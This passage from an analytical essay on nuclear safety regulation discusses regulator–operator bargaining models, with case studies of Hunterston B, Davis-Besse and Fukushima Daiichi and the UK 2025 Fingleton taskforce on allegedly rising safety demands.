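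*Policing Pollution* (1982), an empirical study of officers who controlled what firms could discharge into public sewers, likewise examined how much the outcome depended on the officers' discretion. It paid particular attention to how they viewed the cost of compliance to traders and the cost of non-compliance to society. These are roughly the two sides of Asquith's scales in *Edwards*, although the officers were enforcing a different law.

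It is unclear how much of this applies to nuclear inspectors. Water officers dealt with frequent small breaches and had weak sanctions, whereas ONR deals with rare but potentially enormous harm and can keep a reactor shut. A nuclear inspector therefore has less need to bluff about the penalty. But closing a power station over one pump would be so drastic that an operator might not believe the threat.

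Researchers can also study the language of these negotiations. *Regulatory Conversations* (Black, 2002) proposes analysing regulation through the communication between everyone involved in it. The article is theoretical and reports no fieldwork with inspectors. Black argues that regulation is "in large part a communicative process" and that language frames how people think and is closely tied to power. In a safety case, for example, it may matter whether the two sides call a missing pump a "shortfall" or an "opportunity for improvement", because "shortfall" implies that the operator must act.

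Regulators and operators don't always want to bargain. Black's *Encouraging regulatory conversations*, a later report on discussions about regulation, says that both regulators and firms prefer the "comfortable certainties of checklists" to regulation by outcomes. A checklist gives an inspector a defence if something goes wrong and lets a firm know when it has finished.

### Scholz's enforcement game

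The officers in these studies would meet the same firms again, which gave both sides a reason to cooperate. Scholz examined this in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), using a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but both end up worse off if neither cooperates.

His figures are loosely based on two air pollution disputes in California. In one, the firm and the agency cooperated, and the firm changed its production process instead of installing the scrubber that the law required. This cut emissions further and cost less. In the other, the firm fought the agency for years before installing the smallest scrubber it legally could. Scholz estimated the results of both and added two hypothetical outcomes, in which one side takes advantage of the other:

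| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million, 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4 million, 125 tons removed |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million, 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3 million, 75 tons removed |

The firm saves $1 million a year by evading, whether the agency is flexible or strict. The agency removes 25 more tons of pollution a year by being strict, whatever the firm does. If they meet only once, the firm should therefore evade and the agency should be strict, so the firm pays $3 million and the agency removes 75 tons. Both would have done better by cooperating, because the firm would have paid $2 million and the agency would have removed 100 tons.

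The real firm and agency in the cooperative case worried about this. The firm had to develop its new process without formal approval, and the agency had to let it do so without knowing whether the firm's estimates were accurate. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone.

Repeated dealings change the calculation. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, which means that it starts out flexible and afterwards treats the firm as the firm treated it in the previous round. The firm's choice then depends on how much it cares about the future. Let *w* be the value today of $1 in the next round, allowing for both interest and the chance that there won't be a next round. The firm's total costs, in millions of dollars, are:

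- Always comply: 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − *w*)
- Always evade: 1 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 1 + 3*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Complying is cheaper when *w* is greater than 0.5. Scholz takes 0.8 as typical of an industrial company at the time, based on a 20% cost of capital. At that value, a firm that always complies pays $10 million in total, one that always evades pays $13 million, and one that alternates pays about $11.7 million. A selfish firm would therefore cooperate, as long as the agency reliably punishes evasion and forgives a firm that starts complying again.

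Nuclear regulation appears well suited to this kind of cooperation, because an operator is in close contact with its regulator and may deal with the same one for decades. Scholz cites figures showing that the US workplace safety agency OSHA, which had a reputation for strictness, had 1,515 sites per inspector, while a more cooperative dairy inspectorate in California had 63. He expects cooperation to fail when a firm has no future to protect, for example because it is nearly bankrupt. A reactor about to close permanently might present the same problem, although its owner may have other plants.

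Cooperation also depends on the agency discovering evasion. Scholz represents uncertainty by making each round longer. If the agency takes two years instead of one to find out what the firm did, *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.64. By the same arithmetic, it falls to 0.41 if the agency takes four years, and evasion becomes the better choice for the firm. A weak assumption in a nuclear safety case could go unnoticed for the life of the plant, since the accident that would expose it will almost certainly never happen. The inspector and operator could then have a long, friendly relationship without either having a reason to re-examine the assumption. In a study Scholz cites, many OSHA inspectors remembered at least one firm that had deceived them after good relations made their inspections more casual.

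Complacency can also come from the agency's own incentives. In the table, strict enforcement removes 25 more tons than flexibility. If an agency values the political support it gets for being flexible more than those 25 tons, it will be flexible even towards firms that evade, so firms will evade. Scholz calls this combination "the enforcement equivalent of capture". The people who breathe the pollution are not players in the game, so they can influence the result only by changing what the agency wants.

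The model can produce ratcheting as well. Suppose an agency has $100 to spend on inspecting each of 100 firms, but needs only $80 for one that cooperates. As more firms comply, the agency can spend the savings on inspecting all of them more closely. Once they all comply, each again receives $100 of inspection, the amount the agency originally needed for evaders. A single firm that rebelled would be worse off, because the agency could take $1 from each of the other 99 and spend $199 on the rebel. The agency could then raise its standard and repeat the process.

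The firms could stop this by resisting together, but each would rather leave the resistance to the others. This problem is smaller in an industry with very few operators. Scholz thinks that an isolated regulator of a single, well-organised industry may have to accept a lower standard of compliance than it could get from separate firms. The model therefore does not settle whether repeated bargaining weakens or strengthens safety demands in a nuclear industry. It also treats every failure to comply as evasion, whereas an operator that refuses to buy a pump may honestly believe that the pump isn't worth the money. Scholz left testing the model against real enforcement records to later work.

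### Who can afford to wait

In Scholz's model, firms choose how to behave over many rounds. A simpler model of a single dispute can show why a builder and the operator of a running plant might respond differently to the same demand. This illustrative model uses invented figures and does not come from any of these studies.

An inspector asks for a measure that costs *C*. If the operator contests the demand, it has a probability *p* of avoiding the cost altogether. The dispute lasts *T* months and costs the operator *D* for each month of delay. The operator should contest the demand if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the delay:

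*pC* > *DT*

Suppose the operator has an even chance of persuading ONR that it doesn't need the £20 million pump. The expected saving is 0.5 × £20 million, or £10 million. The dispute would delay the operator's new reactor by three months, and each month would cost £30 million in interest, wages and lost sales. The delay would cost £90 million in total, so the operator buys the pump. With the same odds and the same delay, it would concede any demand that cost less than £180 million. It would contest the pump only if it expected to settle the dispute within about ten days.

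Suppose the reactor is already running and can keep running while the two sides argue, so *D* is zero. The operator has the same expected saving of £10 million and subtracts only what it pays its engineers and lawyers. Even an operator that is certain to lose gains a little by putting off the expense. If its money earns 8% a year, keeping £20 million for another three months is worth £400,000.

Under these assumptions, demands should accumulate before a plant starts operating, because the builder concedes them one after another. Afterwards, the operator should contest new demands and postpone the measures it can't avoid. Builders' complaints about changes to reactor designs fit the first prediction. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio kept it running while arguing for a later inspection, which fits the second. Neither example tests the model. The dispute at Hunterston B in Scotland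 was different, because the reactor was shut and the argument was about cracks in graphite that nobody could replace, so the operator had no safety measure to buy.

The cost of delay is the weakest part of the calculation. Three months of argument about a pump won't delay a reactor by three months if the builders are still waiting for the turbine. A month's delay may also cost very little at the design stage, before the developer has borrowed most of the money. This gives operators another reason to raise difficult questions early. The builder in the example is vulnerable mainly because the question came up late.

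A regulator can also make delay expensive for a running plant. At the same £30 million a month, a three-month shutdown would cost £90 million, so a one-in-nine chance of ONR ordering one if the operator contested the demand would cancel the expected saving of £10 million. The operator's decision then depends on whether it believes ONR would shut the plant over a pump. It may also concede a demand it could defeat, because it will need the same inspectors' cooperation next year, which is Scholz's point about repeated dealings.

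The model leaves out why an inspector would make the demand. ONR doesn't receive the £20 million, and its inspectors have no obvious reason to want a pump that does no good. But they bear little of the cost of the delay, so they have less reason than the builder to drop a request when they are unsure of its value. The builder would buy the pump whether or not it made the reactor noticeably safer, and the operator of the running plant would contest it either way. A record of which demands each had accepted would therefore be very weak evidence of which ones were worth making.

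## Cases in which a nuclear regulator accepted a smaller margin

In each of the three cases below, a nuclear plant ran with a smaller safety margin than its regulator had originally relied on. Three questions help to separate a justified reduction from margin erosion:

- Did new evidence precede the change? A reduction accepted without any is margin erosion by definition.
- Did anyone independent of the operator check the evidence? The operator usually produces it.
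- Was delay profitable? An operator whose plant keeps running during the argument can gain by prolonging it, as the delay model above suggests, so its reassurances need closer checking.

The third question is about motive, and a "yes" proves little by itself, because a profitable delay may also be safe. Three cases also cannot show how often regulators give way, especially since two of them are well known because of what happened afterward.

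### Hunterston B

Hunterston B, on the west coast of Scotland, had two advanced gas-cooled reactors, a type found only in Britain. Each core was a stack of about 3,000 graphite bricks, locked together by graphite keys that fitted into slots called keyways. Fuel and control rods moved through vertical channels in the stack. After decades of radiation the bricks shrink, and cracks form in them, starting at the keyways. Nobody can replace the bricks.

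One cracked brick does little harm, but a core with many might shift in an earthquake and bend a channel so badly that its control rod would not go in. The rods are needed to shut the reactor down, so EDF, the operator, had to show that they would still go in during an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years. It had backups, including 12 rods of a more flexible design that could shut the reactor down without the others, but its safety case relied on every rod going in.

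ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) describes two limits in EDF's 2016 safety case. EDF had calculated that the core would still function with 700 cracked bricks, the "damage tolerance level". To stay well below that, EDF committed not to run a reactor with more than 350, the "operational allowance".

In March 2018 EDF shut Reactor 3 for an inspection. It had told ONR beforehand that it would need a new safety case if it found more than 13 newly cracked bricks, and it found 25. Eleven of them had cracked because a neighbouring brick had cracked, an effect EDF's forecasts had left out. EDF then inspected many more channels and used a statistical model to estimate the total in the core. ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) gives a central estimate of about 377 cracked bricks, and no more than 505 with 99.9% confidence.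 Reactor 3 had therefore probably passed the allowance while it was running.

EDF kept Reactor 3 shut and asked to restart Reactor 4 first. Reactor 4's core was about nine months younger. An inspection in October 2018 had put it at no more than 319 cracked bricks, but it would soon have passed 350 as well. EDF therefore proposed higher limits, and in 2020 it changed them again for Reactor 3:

| Cracked bricks | Safety case of 2016 | Reactor 4, August 2019 | Reactor 3, August 2020 |
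|---|---|---|---|
| Operational allowance | 350 | 700 | None |
| Cautious forecast for the end of the permitted period | Not applicable | 467 | 781 |
| Damage tolerance level | 700 | 1,331 | 1,331 |
| Permitted running time | Set after each inspection | About 4 months | About 6 months |

EDF arrived at the figure of 1,331 by analysis rather than physical testing. It assumed that every fuel brick in five layers of the central core, and a fifth of those in a sixth layer, had cracked, then calculated whether a core in that state would still work.

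#### The earthquake calculation

The earthquake was the hardest part of the argument. ONR's graphite inspector had already told EDF it needed a better model before it could raise the allowance. The old model ran the same earthquake three times and removed some of the overloaded keys between runs, so during each run the core was still supported by keys that should have broken. EDF's new model broke each key as soon as it was overloaded.

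The new model scored each control rod channel on how far it bent, with 1 as the acceptable limit. In a heavily cracked core, one channel scored 1.54. EDF dismissed some of the other scores above 1 as artefacts of the model, and the inspector accepted this, but EDF treated the 1.54 as real.

EDF then argued that the simulated shaking was too severe because the model of how an earthquake travels from the ground through the reactor's concrete vessel contained unrealistic constraints. When EDF removed them, a comparable core scored 0.22 under the same ground motion. The inspector concluded that EDF could demonstrate tolerance to the earthquake only with the revised vessel model.

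After a more realistic model of the core gave an unacceptable answer, EDF changed another part of the calculation, the vessel model, until the answer was acceptable. This order of events looks suspicious, though the change may have been right. An ONR civil engineer assessed the new vessel model separately and was satisfied with it, but asked the graphite inspector to consider less favourable assumptions about the vessel. In one test, these assumptions roughly doubled the worst score, from 0.2 to 0.4, still well below the limit.

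By 2020 EDF had also found that the building would rock during an earthquake, which the core model had not properly captured, and that some of the keys could be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. Reactor 3's safety case included both findings, which substantially increased the calculated number of overloaded keys and made the case harder to justify.

EDF and ONR discussed at length whether overloaded keys might crack more bricks during the earthquake. EDF estimated that up to 100 more bricks could crack in two or more places. Together with the 49 it expected after six months of running, that made a total of up to about 150, compared with 300 in the damage tolerance level.

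#### ONR's decision

ONR agreed to both restarts only after EDF added to the evidence it first submitted. The proposed limits for Reactor 4 allowed up to 200 bricks with cracks more than 12 mm wide, but none of EDF's original calculations with the revised vessel model included cracks that wide. The inspector called this "a clear shortfall in evidence" and gave the submission an amber rating. EDF then ran ten more simulations with wider cracks. One of the important keys failed in one simulation, but the inspector accepted that this was unlikely to stop a control rod.

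Reactor 4 was also younger. After four months, its core would still be younger than Reactor 3's already was, so EDF had seen in Reactor 3 what cracking looked like at that age. No older reactor offered similar evidence for Reactor 3, whose core was already more cracked than any other of its type. ONR therefore asked for stronger arguments about loose pieces of graphite, which might block the flow of gas that cools the fuel.

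EDF also had to show that the risk was ALARP. It argued that keeping Reactor 4 shut for some months would mean a substantial loss of generation, and that waiting for laboratory tests on bricks with three or more cracks would be grossly disproportionate to the increase in risk. This is an unusual use of *Edwards* because the sacrifice weighed against the risk was the shutdown itself. In a short ALARP assessment, the inspector relied on the flexible control rods and the nitrogen backup, and did not discuss the value of the lost electricity.

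#### Did the margin shrink?

The main defence of the change is that the allowance of 350 was never close to the point of failure. It was half the number EDF had analysed, and even 700 was only the most damage EDF had so far shown to be tolerable. ONR's report on Reactor 3 describes the allowance as "arbitrary". By this argument, exceeding it required EDF to stop and investigate, which it did.

The total number of cracked bricks is also a crude measure. A brick with one narrow crack behaves much like an intact one, and a few badly placed cracks can matter more than hundreds of others. When EDF simulated 64 random arrangements of about 525 cracked bricks, the worst channel scored between 0.1 and 0.3 in all but one. In the other, it scored 0.4, entirely because of four bricks with wide cracks around one control rod channel.

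A critic can object that EDF exceeded the first limit because it had misunderstood how the bricks cracked, which made its next forecast harder to trust. The inspector noted that some of EDF's past predictions had been "not wholly accurate". EDF also dropped the limit it had exceeded from the next safety case for Reactor 3. ONR thought this acceptable because EDF had to stop after six months for another inspection, and because a substantial gap remained between the forecast and the damage tolerance level.

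That gap was 550 bricks, compared with 350 between the two original limits. The margin had grown in bricks but shrunk from half of the damage tolerance level to about 41% of it. It grew in bricks because EDF now believed the core could survive more damage. The reactor itself can only have moved closer to failure, because its bricks kept cracking.

Earlier safety cases had shown some margin beyond the damage tolerance level, but by 2020 the latest one, for Reactor 3, showed none. The inspector thought that the method was "approaching its limit of viability" and that a case for running the reactor any longer would have to remove some of the method's cautious assumptions. He wanted EDF to identify those assumptions and measure their combined effect before removing any.

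In April 2021, ONR allowed each reactor to run for about six more months. World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation* reported that this would be the last period before EDF removed the fuel. Reactor 3 closed in November 2021 and Reactor 4 in January 2022. ONR measured each permitted period by the total heat the core had produced since it first ran, which indicates the core's age. Reactor 3's final permission ended at 16.7 terawatt-days, the same limit as in the 2016 safety case, so EDF never exceeded the original age limit even though it had changed the limit on cracks.

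Hunterston B does reasonably well on the three questions. Each increase followed new evidence, from extra inspections as well as new calculations. The checking was also more than a formality. ONR used statisticians from the Health and Safety Laboratory, specialists from two universities and an independent graphite committee. The statisticians made their own forecast of how wide the cracks would become, and it was slightly more pessimistic than EDF's.

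EDF had a financial interest in restarting Reactor 3 quickly, because the reactor earned nothing for almost two and a half years. According to NucNet, EDF said it had also spent more than £125 million on its investigation.

The reduction therefore looks justified, although part of it rests on a calculation that could not be checked against experience. Nobody can see the keys inside a working core or measure their strength directly. The 1-in-10,000-year earthquake had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in any six-month period, so the reactors' uneventful final years are almost no evidence of whether the rods would have gone in during one.

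### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforced detailed rules and technical specifications attached to each plant's licence, rather than goal-based regulation in the British sense. But in 2001 it negotiated with the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio over a specific date.

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse had a steel lid about 6 inches thick, known as the vessel head. Metal tubes called nozzles passed through it, carrying the equipment that moved the control rods. Engineers had found cracked nozzles at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait.

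FirstEnergy, the operator of Davis-Besse, asked to delay the inspection until the plant's next refuelling shutdown, due to begin on 30 March 2002. The inspection required a shutdown, so this would avoid an extra one. FirstEnergy argued on technical grounds that any cracks would not become dangerous before then. The NRC's staff made their own estimate of the risk and on 21 November 2001 sent the commissioners a draft order to shut down the plant.

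The NRC never issued the shutdown order. Instead, a week later, it agreed that Davis-Besse could run until 16 February if FirstEnergy took extra precautions, such as assigning an additional operator to the control room. FirstEnergy had asked for 89 days beyond the deadline and received 47. The threat of a shutdown probably helped shorten the delay, but the result looks more like a compromise between the two dates than an engineering judgment.

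After the shutdown, workers found that acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten a hole in the vessel head. The hole was about 4 by 5 inches across and about 6 inches deep, according to NRC (2002). Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at the bottom, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that cooling water would have escaped if the lining had given way. If the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004.

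#### The dispute over the cost

The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the decision and concluded in December 2002 that it was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC had an official goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on operators, and Bell thought the delay served this goal at the expense of timely inspections. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when it should have asked whether it had reasonable assurance of safety.

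The commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that running the plant until 16 February posed no significant safety concern. The August request had always allowed operators to justify a later date. The nozzle cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and none posed an immediate hazard. Meserve considered it unfair to judge the staff by the corrosion in the vessel head, which they had not known about.

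The last point is partly right. The corrosion had probably been developing for several years, so another 47 days did not create the cavity. But the uncertainty about the plant's condition was a reason to inspect it sooner. Even an accurate forecast of the nozzle cracks could not replace an inspection, which can reveal problems that nobody has predicted.

The agreement was also weaker than "unanimous" suggests. Steven Long, an NRC staff member, wrote to the commissioners that he was one of three people who had voted to issue the shutdown order. The vote was a show of hands at a meeting where managers substantially outnumbered technical reviewers, which is a poor way to assess a technical argument. Bell's report described two votes, so the staff may have reached unanimity later in the discussion.

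GAO asked three engineering professors to examine the NRC's risk estimate. They found that the estimate was flawed and understated the risk, and that the NRC had not analysed its uncertainty. Even this low estimate exceeded the risk the agency generally accepted. GAO could not determine whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had used guidance written for a different kind of decision and did not set out its reasons for more than a year. Meserve admitted that the staff should have documented the decision earlier.

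The NRC could have known more about the corrosion. Its inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid deposits on the vessel head and air monitors clogged with the same material, but did not recognise what these might mean. GAO found that the agency regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, and so inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. This resembles the complacency that Scholz thought good relations could produce. *Agency Response to the Office of the Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reports that NRC staff later described the agency's activities during the plant's April 2000 shutdown as an institutional failure.

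FirstEnergy's evidence was weak, and in 2006 its nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while trying to persuade it to let the Davis-Besse plant run past December 2001. The subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

Davis-Besse does badly on all three questions, so it counts as margin erosion even though the nozzles held. The evidence for waiting was a new argument about nozzles that nobody had yet inspected, and FirstEnergy gave the NRC some false information. The NRC checked the argument with its own estimate, but then accepted more risk than it usually would without explaining why. Outside experts examined the estimate only after the cavity was discovered. FirstEnergy could also keep selling electricity throughout the dispute and avoid an extra shutdown.

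It is harder to establish how much the cost influenced the regulator. Bell inferred a motive from the goals the staff had considered and the decision they reached, but the commissioners denied that the staff had that motive. The staff may have believed the plant was safe and also been relieved not to have to close it.

### Fukushima Daiichi

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the estimated danger rose above what the existing standard covered, and neither the operator nor the regulator acted in time. The operator had not asked for a lower standard.

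When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, it designed for a tsunami about 3.1 metres high, based on waves that reached the area from Chile in 1960. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The ground around four of the plant's six reactors was 10 metres above sea level, so those four appeared to have more than 4 metres to spare.

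In 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami from such an earthquake could reach as high as 15.7 metres at the site. This estimate was 10 metres above the design figure and 5.7 metres above ground level, which left the plant with no margin.

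TEPCO's managers doubted the forecast behind the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. They asked the engineering society to study the method further, which would take years, and kept the plant running without starting work on new defences. TEPCO gave the estimate to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site several metres deep and disabled most of the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted.

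The 2008 estimate was only one calculation, based on a forecast that was disputed at the time, and the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO had modelled. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives of negligence, partly because it was not convinced that the forecast had been reliable enough to require them to stop the plant.

That verdict concerned criminal guilt, which requires a higher standard of proof than a safety decision should. Even an uncertain estimate could justify watertight doors or generators on higher ground, and TEPCO could have installed these while the engineers were still arguing about earthquakes.

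An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament to investigate the accident concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It judged that the regulators had become captive to the industry they were supposed to supervise, partly because the operators knew much more than they did. The regulator also belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. The commission's finding fits the earlier definition of regulatory capture and is much more serious than Bell's finding about the NRC.

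New evidence in this case pointed towards a larger margin, but TEPCO continued to rely on the old one. The request for more study provided little independent check, because power companies were heavily represented on the society's tsunami committee and the regulator received the figure too late. Delay was also profitable, since it postponed the expense of new defences while the reactors kept generating. The margin at Fukushima Daiichi therefore shrank without the regulator formally accepting a smaller one, because the old approval remained in force after the reasons for it had weakened.

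Japan's regime, like America's, was not goal-based in the British sense. It relied on government permits and technical standards, although it left much of the work of estimating tsunami hazards to the operator. Regulators and operators can therefore bargain over safety under any regime, for example over a deadline or the assumptions behind an estimated wave height.

A more important difference between the three cases may be whether the reactors ran while the argument was unresolved. Reactor 3 at Hunterston B stayed shut until EDF had persuaded ONR to allow a restart, but Davis-Besse and Fukushima Daiichi could keep running unless somebody stopped them, so unresolved doubts favoured their operators.

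## Evidence that demands rise, and comparisons across plants and industries

The main British evidence for ratcheting is in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the economist John Fingleton led for the prime minister. His taskforce concluded that operators and inspectors had come to focus on the words "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". It argued that Britain therefore often pays for precautions that give the public no extra protection.

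### The taskforce's examples

The best-documented example is the 2006 reduction in some dose objectives, which followed a fall in the industry's doses. ONR acknowledges in its handbook that estimates of the risk "did not change significantly", so the reduction fits the definition of ratcheting almost exactly.

Fingleton says that operators and inspectors both treat the objectives as targets, whatever ONR intended. He also points out that the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural radiation and medical procedures. This is 135 times the off-site objective of 0.02 mSv, and one transatlantic flight gives a passenger four times that objective.

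These comparisons make the objective look absurd, but whether it is too low depends on how much the last reductions in dose cost. If an operator could halve its neighbours' dose for £100, it should probably do so, even if they would get more radiation from a holiday. Fingleton describes the cost of the last reductions only as "substantial".

He argues that the trend occurs because relevant good practice tends to follow the newest plant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard lets a plant release 100 units of radioactive gas a year. The next designer aims for 80 to avoid an argument with the inspector. Inspectors come to see 80 as good practice, so the designer after that aims for 64. If each new plant goes 20% below the last, the fourth releases about 41 units, although nobody decided that 100 was dangerous. Every reduction might be worth having if the equipment kept getting cheaper,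 but the process includes no check on whether it is.

One example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for Britain's voluntary design assessment. Its pool for used fuel was on the operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing the 30 cm lifting limit at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, as relevant good practice. The alternatives they raised included two lifting systems, major changes to the building, and a ramp that would have required a 230-metre structure and a redesign of the whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a dispute that took significant time and money.

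An inspector asked whether a familiar precaution applied to an unfamiliar design, the company showed that it didn't, and ONR dropped the demand, so this is not quite a case of a rising standard. The complaint is about how much it cost to answer the question, and Fingleton doesn't give a figure for that either.

The same reactor did get extra air filters, on the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton puts the reduction in emissions at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters reduce a neighbour's dose by 0.0001 mSv a year. Using ONR's figure of a 5% risk of death per sievert, that lowers the neighbour's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million.

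If 100,000 neighbours all received the full reduction for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.03 deaths. At an illustrative £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £60,000, and even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would not have to spend more than £600,000. Fingleton calls the filters expensive but does not give their price. This calculation covers only routine releases, and the filters might be worth much more after an accident that damaged fuel.

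At Winfrith, a nuclear site that is being decommissioned, contractors had been removing asbestos from an old reactor for four years when a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of their approved work plan. The operator had to obtain its own asbestos licence, although the contractor already held one and the work had not changed. The 12-month delay cost about £4 million, and postponing the next phase cost another £4.5 million. The regulatory demand rose without any change in the risk, but the dispute was about asbestos licensing, so it is weak evidence of how ONR judges reactor safety.

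Fingleton's main example of successful resistance is the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less onerous earthquake protection at a new facility. He presents this as what can happen when an operator defends a proportionate position. He may be right, but he doesn't describe the evidence about earthquakes. Without it, the saving could equally be a sign of eroded safety margins, because an operator would also save money if it persuaded the regulator to accept too little protection.

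### "Appropriate tension"

Fingleton thinks good decisions require some tension between the operator and the regulator. The operator should work out for itself when risk is ALARP and defend that position, and the regulator should test it. He says the present relationship lacks "appropriate tension" because the operator too often guesses what the regulator will accept, then adds a little more in case that isn't enough. An inspector may say a proposal isn't good enough but decline to say what would be, since finding the answer is the operator's job. If the operator does more than it needs to, the inspector might not say so.

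Operators behave this way because adding another safeguard usually looks cheaper than arguing, much as the delay model above would predict for a builder. Some companies new to Britain also worry that objecting will damage their reputation with the regulator. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so operators have little financial reason to resist.

One operator told the taskforce that it had decided against building parts of a plant as factory-made modules, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the idea. The regulator said nobody had asked it about using modules. If this is typical, much of the ratcheting happens without any demand from an inspector, and even a complete record of ONR's demands would not include it.

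ONR broadly accepts this account. According to ONR's *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025), operators don't often challenge its decisions, even though it publishes procedures for doing so. Alliance Manchester Business School reviewed ONR's culture in 2023, at ONR's request, and found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

The two sides therefore agree that challenges are rare, which makes this the best-supported part of Fingleton's argument. But the rarity of challenges doesn't show that the demands are excessive, because operators would also seldom object if most of what inspectors asked for was sensible.

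### How strong is this evidence?

The prime minister asked the taskforce for reforms that would help Britain build nuclear projects faster without compromising safety, and Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. A call for evidence on those terms was likely to attract companies with complaints about delay, while an operator that had persuaded an inspector to drop a demand for a useful safeguard would have had no reason to respond.

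Fingleton also chose not to cite the submissions and supporting evidence behind his case studies in the main text, partly so that people would speak openly. This is understandable, but readers can't check whether the inspectors remember the 230-metre ramp in the same way. He reports that most operators use qualitative arguments to show that risk is ALARP and seldom calculate costs against benefits. This weakens his case a little, because it is hard to show that the precautions were disproportionate without these calculations.

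Campaigners had already made a similar objection to the interim report. In *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce*, a response hosted on the campaign group Stop Sizewell C's website, the ONR-NGO Forum's member groups called the report "opaque and unsubstantiated". They thought the taskforce had ignored other causes of delay, such as poor project management and politicians' unrealistic promises, and suspected that "more proportionate" was a euphemism for "more lenient".

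Critics of the final report have mostly attacked its environmental sections. D&S IFCA, the fisheries and conservation authority for the Devon and Severn coast, says the report's conclusions rely heavily on flawed evidence about the Hinkley Point C power station. Beyond Nuclear International's *No Three Mile Island in Suffolk* (2026) includes a complaint from another campaign group, Together Against Sizewell C, that the reforms' claimed benefits for nature are unsubstantiated. These objections aren't directly about nuclear safety, but they are a reason to publish the underlying evidence.

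ONR and the campaign groups both cite a survey that ONR commissioned in 2024, which had 150 responses. ONR (2025) told the taskforce that 72% of respondents considered ONR proportionate. The ONR-NGO Forum groups add that only 9% disagreed, and that nobody at the sites of new reactors did. The survey is reasonable evidence that most respondents are content with ONR, but a regulator that required too little might get an even higher rating.

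ONR acknowledged to the taskforce that in some cases operators' or regulators' reading of the law had led to disproportionate outcomes. It said that during the 1990s and 2000s both ONR and the operator of Sellafield, a site with large stores of old radioactive waste, had become too bureaucratic and at times too cautious, and had tended to "gold plate" engineering and safety cases. In 2014 six organisations, including ONR, began meeting to remove obstacles to the clean-up, and ONR says the group has brought some of that work forward by decades.

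The Sellafield case is more persuasive evidence than the ramp because the regulator, ONR, was criticising its own past conduct, though it was also promoting the remedy. If ONR is right, excessive caution made the site more dangerous, because the waste stayed in ageing ponds and silos while those involved perfected the plans for removing it.

### Demands that are now falling

When Fingleton's final report appeared in November 2025, ONR (2025) welcomed it and offered to remove "any unnecessary burden", but did not discuss the individual cases. MPs questioned Paul Fyfe, one of ONR's directors, the following April, at a hearing transcribed in the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026). He agreed that people had sometimes looked for perfection when something less would have been good enough, and also said that nothing in the taskforce's report suggested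 that ONR should reduce its standards.

Ministers went further in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), saying that the sector's interpretation of tolerable risk had become too cautious and that the 0.02 mSv objective led regulators to impose upgrades with "no health benefits". But they kept the linear no-threshold assumption, under which every reduction in dose has some benefit. Their argument would have been stronger if they had said the benefits were too small to justify the cost.

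Besides relaxing the off-site objective described earlier, ONR's July 2026 proposals would raise the yearly figure for employees who don't work directly with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv, and one of its off-site figures for faults from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. ONR published them while still waiting for the findings of an expert panel that ministers had asked to report by June. By mid-September, ONR and the Environment Agency had told ministers what they were changing to speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

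Neither the 2006 reduction nor the proposed increase followed new evidence about the harm radiation does. Anyone who calls the reduction ratcheting should also ask whether the increase is erosion, although ONR has at least given practical reasons for the increase.

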